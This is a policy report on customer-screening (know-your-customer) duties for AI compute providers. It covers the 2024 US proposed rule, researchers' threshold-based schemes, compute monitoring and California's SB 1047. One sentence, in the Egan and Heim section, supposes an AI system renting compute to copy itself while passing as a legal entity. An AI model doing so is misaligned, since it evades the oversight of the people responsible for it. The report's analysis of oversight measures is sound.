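# Gaps in know-your-customer rules for rented AI computing power

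## What is customer screening for AI compute, and who rents compute out?

Customer screening for AI compute means checking who customers are before or while renting them the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence models. This computing power, or compute, comes from specialized chips, most of them Nvidia's. Few AI developers own all the chips they depend on. Most rent at least some from cloud companies, which keep the chips in data centers and give customers access over the internet. Governments and researchers have proposed that these companies verify each customer's identity and ownership and, in some cases, report very large computing jobs to the government. Such requirements are usually called know-your-customer (KYC) rules, a term from banking.

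The United States has the most detailed rules and proposals. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, proposed a general duty of this kind in January 2024. Since 19 November 2026 it has also required licenses for chips that serve certain foreign-headquartered customers. The reach of any such duty depends on who sells compute and in what form, and the market is more varied than the term "cloud provider" suggests.

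### From banks to clouds

A US bank must collect and verify a new customer's name, address, date of birth and identification number. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify the people who own or control it. The bank keeps records, watches for unusual activity and reports suspicious transactions to the Treasury. These duties fall to banks because money launderers need bank accounts, and banks, unlike the government, deal with them directly.

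Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, applied the same reasoning to cloud computing. Since October 2022, US export controls have restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. But a Chinese company could still rent those chips in a data center abroad, and at the time US cloud companies had no duty to verify who their customers were. Egan and Heim made a parallel argument about safety. Training the most capable models takes so much compute that most developers cannot practically build their own data centers, so anyone training one is likely to rent compute from a provider.

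Rented computing power is also easier for a regulator to monitor and restrict than chips that are sold. Once a chip has left the country, the seller cannot take it back or control its use, and the buyer can pool it with others. A cloud company can cut off a customer at any time. It already meters use because it bills by the chip-hour, and Egan and Heim point out that it can convert chip-hours into a total number of operations without looking at the customer's data. They therefore preferred monitoring and targeted restrictions to a blanket ban on Chinese use of US clouds. They expected a ban to reduce US companies' market share and push China toward its own chips.

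The comparison with banking is imperfect. A bank sees the amount of each payment and usually where it goes. A company that rents out bare machines sees how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but usually much less of what the customer does with them. Compute sellers can therefore most readily report who their customers are and how much compute they use.

### What the customer rents

Cloud companies sell access at several levels, and the legal texts turn on the differences.

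Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is the rental of processors, storage or networks on which the customer runs software it chooses. For example, a start-up that rents eight AI chips for a weekend to run its own training program is buying IaaS.

With platform as a service (PaaS), the customer builds software or trains a model on a managed service without controlling the underlying machines. A retailer might upload its sales records, choose a type of model from a menu and get back a trained forecasting tool. The cloud company decides which chips to use.

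Software as a service (SaaS) is further up and includes access to a finished model. For example, a shop buys model access when it pays a language model provider for each answer to questions sent from the shop's website by customers. The questions and answers usually travel through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another.

A law that covers only IaaS can miss the same activity on PaaS. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, raised this problem in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief on a bill in Congress that would give BIS clear authority over remote access to controlled chips. The Senate text covered only IaaS, so a company that the bill would stop from renting bare machines to train a model could train it on a managed platform instead. IAPS recommended adding PaaS. The House version appeared to extend to SaaS as well,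 which would bring access to US models themselves under the same authority.

### Measuring compute

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes, whereas the speed of a chip is the number it can perform per second.

US export controls measure a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. For example, Nvidia's data sheet for the most powerful version of the H100, a 2022 chip that has become the industry's yardstick, lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure includes the gain from "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. The export rules exclude this gain, which leaves half, or 1,979 trillion.

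TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The same chip handles 16-bit numbers at half the speed, 989.5 trillion operations per second, and 989.5 × 16 is again 15,832. Multiplying by bit length therefore gives a chip the same rating whichever of the two precisions its maker advertises.

The size of a computing job depends on how many chips it uses, how fast they run and for how long. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100s for thirty days (about 2.59 million seconds) and runs them at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed of 989.5 trillion FLOP per second. The job comes to 1,000 × 989.5 trillion × 0.4 × 2.59 million, or roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. The 40 percent is an assumption, since a seller knows the number of chips and the hours from its own bills but has to estimate how heavily the customer used them.

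Many market researchers use H100-equivalents to add up different chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, calculates them by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100. Google's TPUv7 has a peak rate about 2.3 times as high, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion is rough, since chips with the same peak rate can perform differently on real work.

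### The sellers

Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, though analysts often add Oracle and Meta. Neoclouds are newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. CoreWeave is the largest, and others include Nebius, Nscale and Lambda.

Resellers buy capacity from a company that has chips and rent it on under their own name, so that the chip owner may know the reseller and nobody behind it. This is not only a trade for small firms. Microsoft, Epoch AI notes, takes some compute from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers. A GPU marketplace goes a step further from ownership. It matches buyers with chips that many other parties own, much as a holiday-rental site lists other people's apartments. (GPU, for graphics processing unit, is the common name for the kind of chip Nvidia sells.)

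An inference provider runs models on its own or rented chips and sells the outputs, usually through an API. "Inference" means running a model after training. A foreign cloud, from the standpoint of US law, is one headquartered outside the United States, such as China's Alibaba Cloud. These categories overlap. For example, Nebius is a neocloud headquartered in Amsterdam, and the hyperscalers sell access to models as well as bare machines.

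Estimates of market share measure different things. Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI chips. Nvidia reports its sales by type of customer, and secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) summarizes the latest filing. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, tracks cloud companies' revenue. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives the firm's latest shares for the whole cloud market, and the firm's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026) covers neoclouds separately.

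| Source | What it measures | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | AI chips owned, in H100-equivalents | End of 2025 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle 71%; everyone else 29% |
| secwatch.observer | Nvidia's data center sales, in dollars | Quarter to 25 October 2026 | Hyperscale $60.1 billion (56%); AI clouds, industrial and enterprise $47.5 billion (44%) |
| Haranas | Revenue from all cloud infrastructure services, AI or not | Third quarter of 2026 | Of $168 billion: Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, Oracle 4%, Alibaba 4%, SpaceX 3%, CoreWeave 2%, Anthropic 2% |
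| Synergy Research Group | Neocloud revenue | Fourth quarter of 2025 | $9 billion, up 223% in a year |

The first two rows seem to conflict. By Epoch's count, the five largest owners' share of the total rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. Yet Nvidia's sales to everyone else grew by 195 percent in the year to October 2026, against 110 percent for its data center business as a whole. This is partly because Epoch counts the chips that Google and Amazon design themselves, which Nvidia's accounts leave out. The periods also differ, since Epoch's series stops before the 2026 sales began, and Epoch measures the whole stock of chips while Nvidia reports one quarter's sales.

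The trend away from hyperscalers is not entirely smooth either. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors in August that other customers would come to make up roughly half of the data center business (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*). Hyperscalers bought $49 billion of $89 billion, or 55 percent, in the quarter she was reporting on, and their share rose by one percentage point in the next quarter.

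None of these figures shows the share of rented AI compute that each kind of seller provides, which is what a regulator would most like to know. Epoch's 71 percent includes Meta, which has no cloud division, and all the chips that Google and the others keep for their own products. Nvidia's 44 percent combines neoclouds with manufacturers and government-backed projects that may rent nothing out. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the owners outside its main categories. Synergy's market shares cover web hosting and databases as well as AI, and may count some chips twice. Synergy ranks Anthropic as a seller, but Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* describes both Anthropic and OpenAI as relying mainly on chips rented from companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. When Anthropic sells an answer from its Claude models, one of these cloud companies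 has usually been paid for the same chip.

Epoch AI considers Amazon, Microsoft and Google "almost certainly" the three largest AI clouds. A duty to screen customers that applied only to those three would probably cover a large part of the rented compute, but it would leave out the neoclouds, whose revenue more than tripled in a year.

The number of sellers is harder to determine. Haranas names 21 companies with roughly 1 percent or more of the cloud market, but several of them rent out few AI chips or none. Epoch AI lists four major neoclouds and adds that there are "at least dozens more". ABI Research, another market research firm, counted 558 data centers operated by neoclouds in 2025, but one company can run many of them. Neoclouds also vary widely in size. According to Epoch, CoreWeave had 850 megawatts of active data center power capacity, which probably made it a larger owner of compute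 than Elon Musk's xAI at the end of 2025. A small neocloud may have a single site. None of these counts has a separate category for resellers or for the individual hosts on GPU marketplaces.

### Three aims

Screening duties serve three different aims, and a rule written for one of them can do very little for the others.

The oldest purpose of customer screening is to catch malicious cyber users, who rent servers under false names to break into networks or run frauds. Much of this needs only ordinary servers and may involve very little money. A rule that applied only above some large quantity of compute would exempt nearly all of these customers, so sellers have to establish the identity of small customers too.

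Detecting frontier training runs is a different problem, because the customer may be a famous American company with nothing to hide, and the size of the job is what matters. "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose ones, which could have dangerous abilities, and the government wants to learn early when somebody is training one. Egan and Heim wanted reports of these runs to warn of sudden advances and help officials identify which developers to talk to. They also thought identity checks could be useful if an AI system tried to rent compute to copy itself, since it would have to pass as a legal entity.

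Screening serves this aim only when a developer rents its compute from another company. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, but Google DeepMind trains on its parent company's chips, so there is no outside seller to screen it. Egan and Heim therefore suggested that large technology companies might have to keep similar records of their own internal use. Frontier developers also make up a smaller part of the market than their prominence suggests. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had under 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of perhaps 16 million in operation worldwide. Most rented compute is therefore probably of little interest for this purpose, and the difficulty is setting a threshold that identifies the rest.

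The last aim is to enforce chip export controls. For years BIS did not treat cloud services as something it could control, a position IAPS traces through advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. The brief cites reports that suggest China is renting at least 670,000 H100-equivalents, which could raise its access to advanced AI compute by 60 percent or more in 2026. Quantity matters here too, since Egan and Heim did not consider a handful of chips in Chinese hands a strategic concern. But the seller first has to know which country the customer is controlled from. A Singapore subsidiary of a company headquartered in Beijing would pass any check designed to catch hackers if it had a real address, a real bank account and an honest director. Only a check on ownership would reveal the parent company.

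## What would the 2024 US proposed rule have required, and of whom?

The 2024 proposed rule would have placed two main duties on US companies that rent out computing infrastructure. They would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and tell the Commerce Department when one of those customers used their machines to train a very large AI model. BIS published the proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), in the Federal Register on 29 January 2024. The rule never took effect, but it remains the fullest US draft of a general screening duty for cloud companies.

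### Two executive orders

The identity checks began as a measure against hackers. On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021). Trump argued that foreign hackers rent US servers for their attacks and move to new ones before investigators can obtain records, and that foreign resellers of US services make them even harder to trace. He gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose a rule. The department asked for public comments that September but didn't propose a rule until more than two years later.

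President Biden added instructions about AI in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to propose a requirement for reports on large training runs by foreign customers, and 180 days to propose one for identity checks by foreign resellers. BIS combined these instructions with the older ones in a single proposal.

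As a result, the AI reporting duty was aimed at hacking. The proposal would have required reports only on models "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity", and only when the customer was foreign. An American developer working for itself could have rented any amount of computing power without triggering a report.

### Sellers and services

The proposed rule would have applied only to sellers that met two conditions. First, the seller had to be a US person, meaning a citizen or permanent resident, a company organized under US law (including its foreign branches), or anyone located in the United States. Second, it had to offer a US product, meaning infrastructure owned by a US person or operated on US territory. A US company's servers in Frankfurt would therefore have counted, as long as the company itself rented them out.

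Many companies do business abroad through subsidiaries instead, and BIS stated that a foreign subsidiary of a US provider is not a US provider. Commenters had asked for this exclusion in 2021, arguing that Trump's order concerned US services and not those of foreign subsidiaries. The rule's treatment of the servers in Frankfurt could therefore have depended on which company signed the customer's contract. However, a subsidiary that sold capacity from its parent's account could still have counted as a foreign reseller, although BIS did not discuss that case.

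| Seller | Treatment under the 2024 proposed rule |
|---|---|
| US company renting out its own machines, at home or through a foreign branch | All duties apply |
| US reseller | All duties apply, but it may adopt the original provider's identification program by agreement |
| Foreign reseller of US infrastructure | Must run its own identification program, which the US provider has to enforce |
| Foreign subsidiary of a US provider | No direct duties |
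| Foreign company renting out its own machines abroad | No duties |

BIS would have regulated foreign resellers through their US suppliers. A US provider would have had to file a yearly certification for each reseller's identification program and give BIS a copy of the program within ten days of a request. The provider would have had to start closing a reseller's account if there was evidence that the reseller had no working program, and end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem. BIS could not estimate how many foreign resellers there were, because cloud companies keep that information confidential, but it guessed that roughly half of US providers had at least one.

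The service also had to qualify as an IaaS product, a definition BIS took from the 2021 order. The main test is whether the customer can run software "that is not predefined". A rented server passes because the customer can install any software, while online payroll software fails because the vendor decides what runs. The definition also covers free trials, virtual machines, where several customers share one physical computer, and "bare-metal" servers, where one customer has the whole machine. Paid access to a finished model through an API fits less easily, since the customer normally sends questions rather than programs.

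PaaS might or might not have counted as IaaS. BIS included "managed" products, in which the seller handles part of the configuration, so a service that ran a customer's own training code on machines the seller managed would probably have qualified. The retailer in the earlier example is probably not buying IaaS, because the seller has chosen all the software.

BIS then made the test less clear in its commentary. It listed content delivery networks (which keep copies of a website close to its visitors), proxy services and domain name resolution among the services it meant to cover, although their customers do not usually install software. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, complained that the definition could mean "virtually any service provided over the Internet" that lets users enter information. This reading gives little weight to the words "not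 predefined", but BIS's examples made it harder to dismiss.

### One foreign customer

Suppose the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company applies to rent eight AI chips from a small US cloud company. The seller would first have to find out whether the applicant and all of its beneficial owners are US persons. If even one were foreign, the rule would cover the account; otherwise it would require nothing more. BIS expected "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claimed to be American, so in practice the seller would have to ask every customer some questions.

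BIS defined a beneficial owner as an individual who owns or controls at least 25 percent of the customer or exercises "substantial control" over it, and it asked commenters what substantial control should mean. If the Singapore company's Beijing parent has thousands of shareholders, perhaps none of them reaches 25 percent, and the seller has to decide who is in control. The required data do not include a parent company's name or headquarters, so a seller that settled on the local director could have recorded a Singapore company, a Singapore address and the director's name without recording the parent in Beijing.

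Before opening an account for a company, the seller would have had to collect the company's legal name and any trade names, its main address, the places from which it would use the service, the country whose law it is organized under, and the names of its beneficial owners. The seller would also have needed an email address, a telephone number and payment details, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet. It would then have had to log the internet addresses from which the customer connected, with the date and time of each access. Trump's 2021 order also listed national identification numbers, but BIS left them out after commenters objected to the burden.

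Each seller would have chosen how to verify this information, using documents, other evidence or both, as long as it could "form a reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. BIS seemed undecided on timing. It would have required verification before an account opened, yet it also told sellers to set terms for customers whose checks were still under way, and it invited comments on whether to allow any access before the checks were finished. If the checks failed, the seller could have refused the account, restricted it, watched it more closely or closed it.

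The seller would have had to keep its records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Once a year, it would have had to send BIS a certification that described its checks, gave its total number of customers, named its foreign resellers and detailed any foreign accounts it could not verify. BIS would not have received a list of customers. A new cloud company would have had to file a certification before serving its first foreign customer.

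None of these steps would have stopped the Singapore company from renting the chips once the seller had identified it. BIS wanted sellers to keep customers' names on file for investigators. It could separately have imposed "special measures" (bans or conditions on accounts) on a foreign person with a pattern of using US services for hacking or offering services that hackers used, and on customers in a country where a significant number of people did either. Chinese ownership alone would not have been grounds for these measures. At best, the proposal would have produced useful evidence for enforcing chip export controls.

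A seller could have asked for an exemption from the identification program if it ran an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program. It would have had to watch for warning signs such as suspicious identity documents or unusual activity, respond to them, train staff, and have its board or a senior manager approve the plan. The Commerce Secretary would have decided after consulting the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence. Belonging to an industry consortium that analyzes signs of abuse and voluntarily helping law enforcement would have counted in the seller's favor. An exempt seller would still have had to report AI training.

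### One training report

BIS illustrated the AI duty with four examples. In the first and simplest, a foreign corporation signs an agreement to train a model on a US provider's machines, and the planned model meets the government's technical conditions. The provider must report to BIS within 15 calendar days of the transaction or of learning about it. If the customer comes through a foreign reseller, the reseller has 15 days to report to the US provider, which must forward the report to BIS within 30 days of the transaction.

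The other examples are less obvious. In one, a US company invests in a foreign company and pays partly in credits for its own computing services, with reason to believe that the recipient will use them to train a large model. In another, a job starts out too small to report and then grows. In the last, a US company trains a model for a foreign client on computers in someone else's building, and the US company, rather than the landlord, has to report the training.

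The trigger would have been the seller's "knowledge" that a transaction will or could result in such a model. BIS proposed a broad definition of knowledge, similar to the one in its export control rules. It would have covered a seller that was aware of a high probability of that result, and BIS could have inferred this awareness if the seller deliberately avoided the facts. The yearly certification would also have had to describe the seller's tools for detecting large training runs, which suggests that BIS expected sellers to look for them.

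In each report, the seller would have given the same identifying information as in the customer's account, plus the estimated number of operations, the expected start and completion dates, and the chip model. The seller would also have had to describe how the trained model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) would be stored and protected, and list any security incidents in the past four years that gave someone unauthorized access to weights or source code. A cloud company knows the chips and the dates from its own records, but it would usually have had to ask the customer about the rest. BIS estimated that a report would take 20 minutes on average, which looks optimistic.

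Sellers would find it harder to know whether a model is large enough to report. BIS based its definition on the "dual-use foundation model" in Biden's order. Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters, is trained on broad data, works across many subjects, and performs well at tasks that seriously threaten security, or could easily be modified to do so. Few sellers could judge that before training began. BIS therefore planned to publish technical conditions in separate interpretive rules, possibly including an amount of training compute, which the proposed rule does not specify.

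Biden's order did contain one, for use until the Commerce Secretary chose another, and it had two parts. Training had to take more than 10²⁶ operations, about a hundred times the thirty-day job on 1,000 H100s in the earlier example. It also had to take place on a cluster with machines in a single data center, linked by networking of over 100 gigabits per second and capable in theory of 10²⁰ operations per second. At the H100's peak 16-bit speed, that capacity requires

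10²⁰ ÷ (989.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 101,000 H100s.

Biden's order did not specify the bit length. If one counts 8-bit operations instead, half as many H100s (about 50,500) are enough. Running at 40 percent of its peak, a cluster with exactly the required capacity would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁶ operations.

A model had to meet both parts of the test, so a developer that used several smaller data centers could have gone well past 10²⁶ operations in total without training a "large AI model" under the interim definition.

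### Large and small sellers

The proposal set no minimum size for the seller or the purchase. BIS described the market as "dominated by four large providers". It considered exempting small companies but decided against it, reasoning that hackers could use even a small unregulated provider to attack the wider network. A neocloud with a single site or an American renting out a few servers would have needed a written identification program, though each seller could have adapted its program to its size and risks. The maximum civil penalty for everyone was $250,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater.

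BIS estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The lower figure includes only a core group of IaaS providers operating in the United States. For the upper figure, BIS added all 1,812 US firms that the Census Bureau classifies as telecommunications resellers, though it acknowledged that most of them probably do not resell cloud services. It estimated the total yearly cost at about $270,000 to $172 million.

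In BIS's low estimate, each seller would spend $4,872 a year to update its program and $1,729 to certify it, however many customers it has. Checking each new account would cost another $39. A seller with ten new foreign accounts in a year would therefore pay about $700 for each, and one with 10,000 would pay about $40. Learning about the rule and setting up the program would add $11,246 at the start. A small reseller that adopted its supplier's program could presumably save some of this. BIS may have underestimated the burden on the largest clouds. It assumed that no company would need to check more than 1,000 new accounts a year, which seems low for a company such as Amazon. It also did not count the cost of checking existing customers.

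The identification duty would have applied to every US seller with a foreign customer, but several provisions suited companies with lawyers and a security department. This was clearest for the exemption, which would have required a formal program and review by five senior officials, though BIS wanted the consortium to lend tools and expertise to smaller members. The AI reports would have concerned even fewer sellers. Under the interim threshold, they would have been required only at sites with the equivalent of at least 50,000 H100s. Such sites were very rare in early 2024, so in practice the reporting duty would have applied to hyperscalers and perhaps the largest neoclouds.

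### The comments

Many of the objections were already on record from 2021, when the department received 21 comments on its first notice. The department learned that cloud companies had no standard set of customer data, though they normally asked for an email address and a means of payment. Many commenters supported keeping records across a broad range of services. Some doubted that identity checks would work, because experienced hackers would get around them. Others warned that foreign customers would move to non-US clouds if the department could restrict their accounts. Some also asked for consistency with European and Californian data protection law. BIS replied that the information was either not protected or fell under an exemption.

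In 2024 the i2Coalition said the proposed rule had "fatal flaws", including a lack of evidence that it would be effective. BIS had itself acknowledged that it lacked the data to put a precise value on the rule's benefits. In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, shared the goal of keeping foreign hackers off US clouds but expected the proposed measures to be ineffective.

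Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology considered customer identification an important step despite its limitations. But they advised BIS not to introduce the AI training reports until it had persuaded allies to adopt matching rules. Their advice makes sense given how few customers the AI reporting duty concerned. A foreign company about to spend a very large sum on a training run has good reason to compare suppliers, and it could choose a cloud provider outside the United States if it disliked the reporting requirement.

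### What became of the proposal

BIS took comments until 29 April 2024 and expected to give companies about a year to comply after it published a final rule, but it did not publish one while Biden was in office. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, now lists as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. This ended the instruction to require AI training reports, the instruction on foreign resellers' identity checks, and the interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Executive Order 13984, which Trump had issued himself, stayed in place, so BIS could still finish the part of the rule about identifying foreign customers, but it would need a new legal basis for the AI reports.

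The same database's entry on the rule, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, lists it as proposed and not finalized, with text collected in March 2025. BIS seems not to have issued a final version or formally withdrawn the proposal since then, and it is unclear whether the department still intends to act on it.

The 2026 remote access rule is separate from the 2024 proposal and has its own number in the government's register of regulations, as the link in the BIS (2026) press release shows. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Whether the chips need a license now depends on the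 location of the parent company, which a seller could have left out of its records under the 2024 proposal.

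## What did researchers propose, and what did they assume about the market?

Researchers proposed a narrower duty than the one BIS drafted. Cloud companies would screen only customers that rent enough compute to train a frontier model, but would include American customers as well as foreign ones. The researchers expected this to affect a few large cloud companies and a few large customers, and to cost little. That expectation depended on there being few big providers, training runs being concentrated in one place, and the US controlling the supply of advanced chips.

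### A threshold that moves

Egan and Heim's 2023 scheme would have applied only to customers whose total FLOP passed a threshold. They suggested an initial threshold equal to the amount used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, which only a handful of models would have reached. Training GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million, so the burden would have fallen on companies that could afford it.

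The compute used for training was doubling every six to twelve months, which multiplies it by 8 to 64 over three years. By then, a threshold fixed at GPT-4's level would cover many companies well behind the frontier. Better algorithms, however, let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, which would be a reason to lower the threshold. Egan and Heim therefore wanted a "dynamic" threshold that government and industry would review regularly, but they gave no formula for changing it.

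A provider learns a customer's total computing use only as the customer uses the chips. Egan and Heim proposed warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, so that the provider could finish its checks in time. If the checks were unfinished when the customer reached the threshold, the provider would cut off access. They expected few customers to reach it unexpectedly, since orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team. They also expected most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it. They inferred this from the cost of training frontier models, not from providers' customer records.

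A customer's total compute use can also overstate the size of its final training run. According to Egan and Heim, developing a model may take two to four times as much compute as the final run, because developers experiment along the way. A customer could therefore reach the threshold with a final run that uses only a quarter to half that much compute.

### Records and high-risk reports

A company above the threshold would have had to provide proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number or similar identifier, and the names of its directors, senior managers and board members. The provider would also have recorded the dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identification numbers of key staff and beneficial owners. It would have checked the answers against official registries, asked what the compute was for, and looked into anyone the customer planned to sublet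 it to. BIS later proposed covering far more customers but collecting much less information about each.

The government would also have defined "high-risk" profiles, and providers would have reported any customer that matched one. Egan and Heim suggested several warning signs:

- a place on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a license to receive certain US technology;
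- owners, managers or board members with strong ties to a country of concern;
- internet connections from such a country, or large flows of data to or from it;
- money from an unclear source;
- a request for far more compute than the leading models need.

The Singapore subsidiary in the earlier example would probably have matched a profile because of its parent in Beijing. A report would not have stopped it from renting chips, since Egan and Heim wanted a rule excluding only unlicensed customers on the Entity List. But with eight chips, it would never have come to anyone's attention. Eight H100s running all year at 40 percent of their peak perform about 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the threshold in Biden's order.

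Egan and Heim also suggested a way to cover smaller customers. Trump's 2021 order already called for identity checks on foreign customers of any size, and they suggested combining it with their own scheme, with light checks for everybody and thorough ones for customers above the threshold.

### Officials to enforce it

The scheme needed a new unit in the Commerce Department to write the rules with industry, enforce them and keep them up to date. Egan and Heim wanted it to draw on BIS, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that polices money laundering. They recommended rewards for whistleblowers and the power to make a provider suspend a customer.

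Banking history suggested that penalties would affect compliance. US regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act for more than a decade, and few banks complied. After regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985, reports rose sharply, as did attempts to avoid them. Enforcement and compliance are expensive. FinCEN's budget for 2024 was $229 million, and US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance in 2022. Egan and Heim hoped to avoid such costs by covering very few customers, but they did not estimate their scheme's cost.

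### Evasion, small providers and foreign ones

Bank customers sometimes split up deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice called structuring. Egan and Heim expected some AI developers to split up large computing projects in the same way. Under their proposal, each provider would have to notice when one customer was using several accounts. Providers would also have to share information to find a customer that bought from several companies. Egan and Heim warned that US antitrust law might restrict this sharing, so they asked the government for guidance and suggested that Congress could pass an exemption.

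The researchers also expected some customers to hide behind shell companies. They thought officials could investigate suspicious customers individually because so few customers would be above the threshold.

The scheme largely left out small providers, because a company without enough chips to take a customer past the threshold would have had no duties. Egan and Heim gave Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Amazon and Oracle as examples of the companies with the most computing power. They mentioned resale mainly in the question about sublessors. The scheme would presumably have covered a reseller with one very large customer, but not one with many medium-sized customers.

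Egan and Heim were more concerned about foreign providers. They thought that if the United States acted alone, customers who valued privacy would move to countries with looser rules, and US companies would lose market share. They proposed starting with Europe, which had about a quarter of the world's data centers, and Japan. An international body would later align the rules, as the Financial Action Task Force does for money laundering. The United States could ultimately withhold chips from countries that refused, but Egan and Heim preferred to begin with diplomacy.

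### What a provider can see

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed four roles for compute providers: protecting models from theft, recording how much compute each customer used, verifying what customers told them, and cutting off those who broke the rules. For example, a developer might say it was training several small models when it was actually training one large enough that the law required a report. The provider would check the claim against the developer's pattern of compute use and could alert the regulator or suspend the account.

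This went well beyond identity checks, and Heim and colleagues had to show that a provider could do it without reading customers' code or data. They reviewed the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them between October 2023 and February 2024. The table summarizes their findings.

| Information | Do providers already collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
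| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use, network traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
| Code, training data, model settings | No | Not applicable, since providers normally cannot inspect it |

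Providers can therefore be more certain of how much computing power a customer uses than of who the customer is. This helps them detect frontier training, where the amount of computing power matters most, but is much less useful for enforcing export controls, which depend on the customer's identity.

Billing records give an upper limit on the size of any single training run. Heim and colleagues calculated that reaching 10²⁶ operations would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 percent of their peak speed. At the 16-bit speed used earlier, about 38,000 would be enough. Either way, a provider could easily identify the customers renting that many chips.

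It is harder to tell what customers are doing with the chips they rent. In early 2024 a large training run was likely to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic between machines and little contact with the internet. Answering users' questions produces a different pattern. In one set of experiments, software trained on measurements of such patterns distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that this result would carry over to commercial clouds, because the experimenters had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and nobody was trying to deceive them. Even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to the government.

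The researchers suggested asking customers to declare what they were doing, and investigating when the measurements did not match the declaration. Finer details, such as which data went into a model, would remain hidden unless "confidential computing" improved. This technique uses protected areas of a chip to let a customer prove one fact about a job while keeping the rest secret.

Heim and colleagues were also more explicit than Egan and Heim about which companies they meant. They focused on companies that own and operate data centers, which leaves it unclear whether resellers are covered. They included PaaS that gives customers enough freedom to run their own work, but excluded services that offer only a finished model. They also included technology companies that use their own chips and, because such companies have little reason to report themselves, proposed whistleblower schemes or direct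 inspections for them.

The researchers worried that new duties could keep smaller providers out of the market and strengthen the hyperscalers. To prevent this, they proposed making the monitoring tools widely available, perhaps as open-source software. But they expected the effect on competition to be limited, because the duties would apply only to providers with large AI clusters.

### California's rule for any operator

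The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) came closest to putting these ideas into law. It was mainly about AI developers, but one section would have applied to any "person that operates a computing cluster", which could be an individual, a company or almost any other nongovernmental organization. The bill didn't name specific cloud companies or set a minimum revenue, so a neocloud with a big enough cluster would have had the same duties as Amazon.

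The bill took its definition of a cluster almost entirely from Biden's order, so a cluster again needed the capacity of at least 50,000 H100s. But it omitted the requirement that the machines be in a single data center, so two sites with a fast enough connection could arguably have counted as one cluster.

An operator would have needed written procedures for any customer using enough compute to train a "covered model". It would have had to:

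- obtain the customer's identity, contact details, source of payment and business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- validate the information and repeat the assessment each time the customer used that much compute again;
- log the internet addresses from which the customer connected;
- keep records for seven years and show them to the state's attorney general on request;
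- be able to shut down the customer's training runs and models promptly.

A California Assembly committee analysis called these "know your customer" requirements, but they were less thorough than the name suggests because the bill did not require identifying the customer's owners. That omission mattered less for a law about dangerous models than it would for export controls. Unlike the 2024 proposed rule, the California bill did not distinguish between foreign and American customers.

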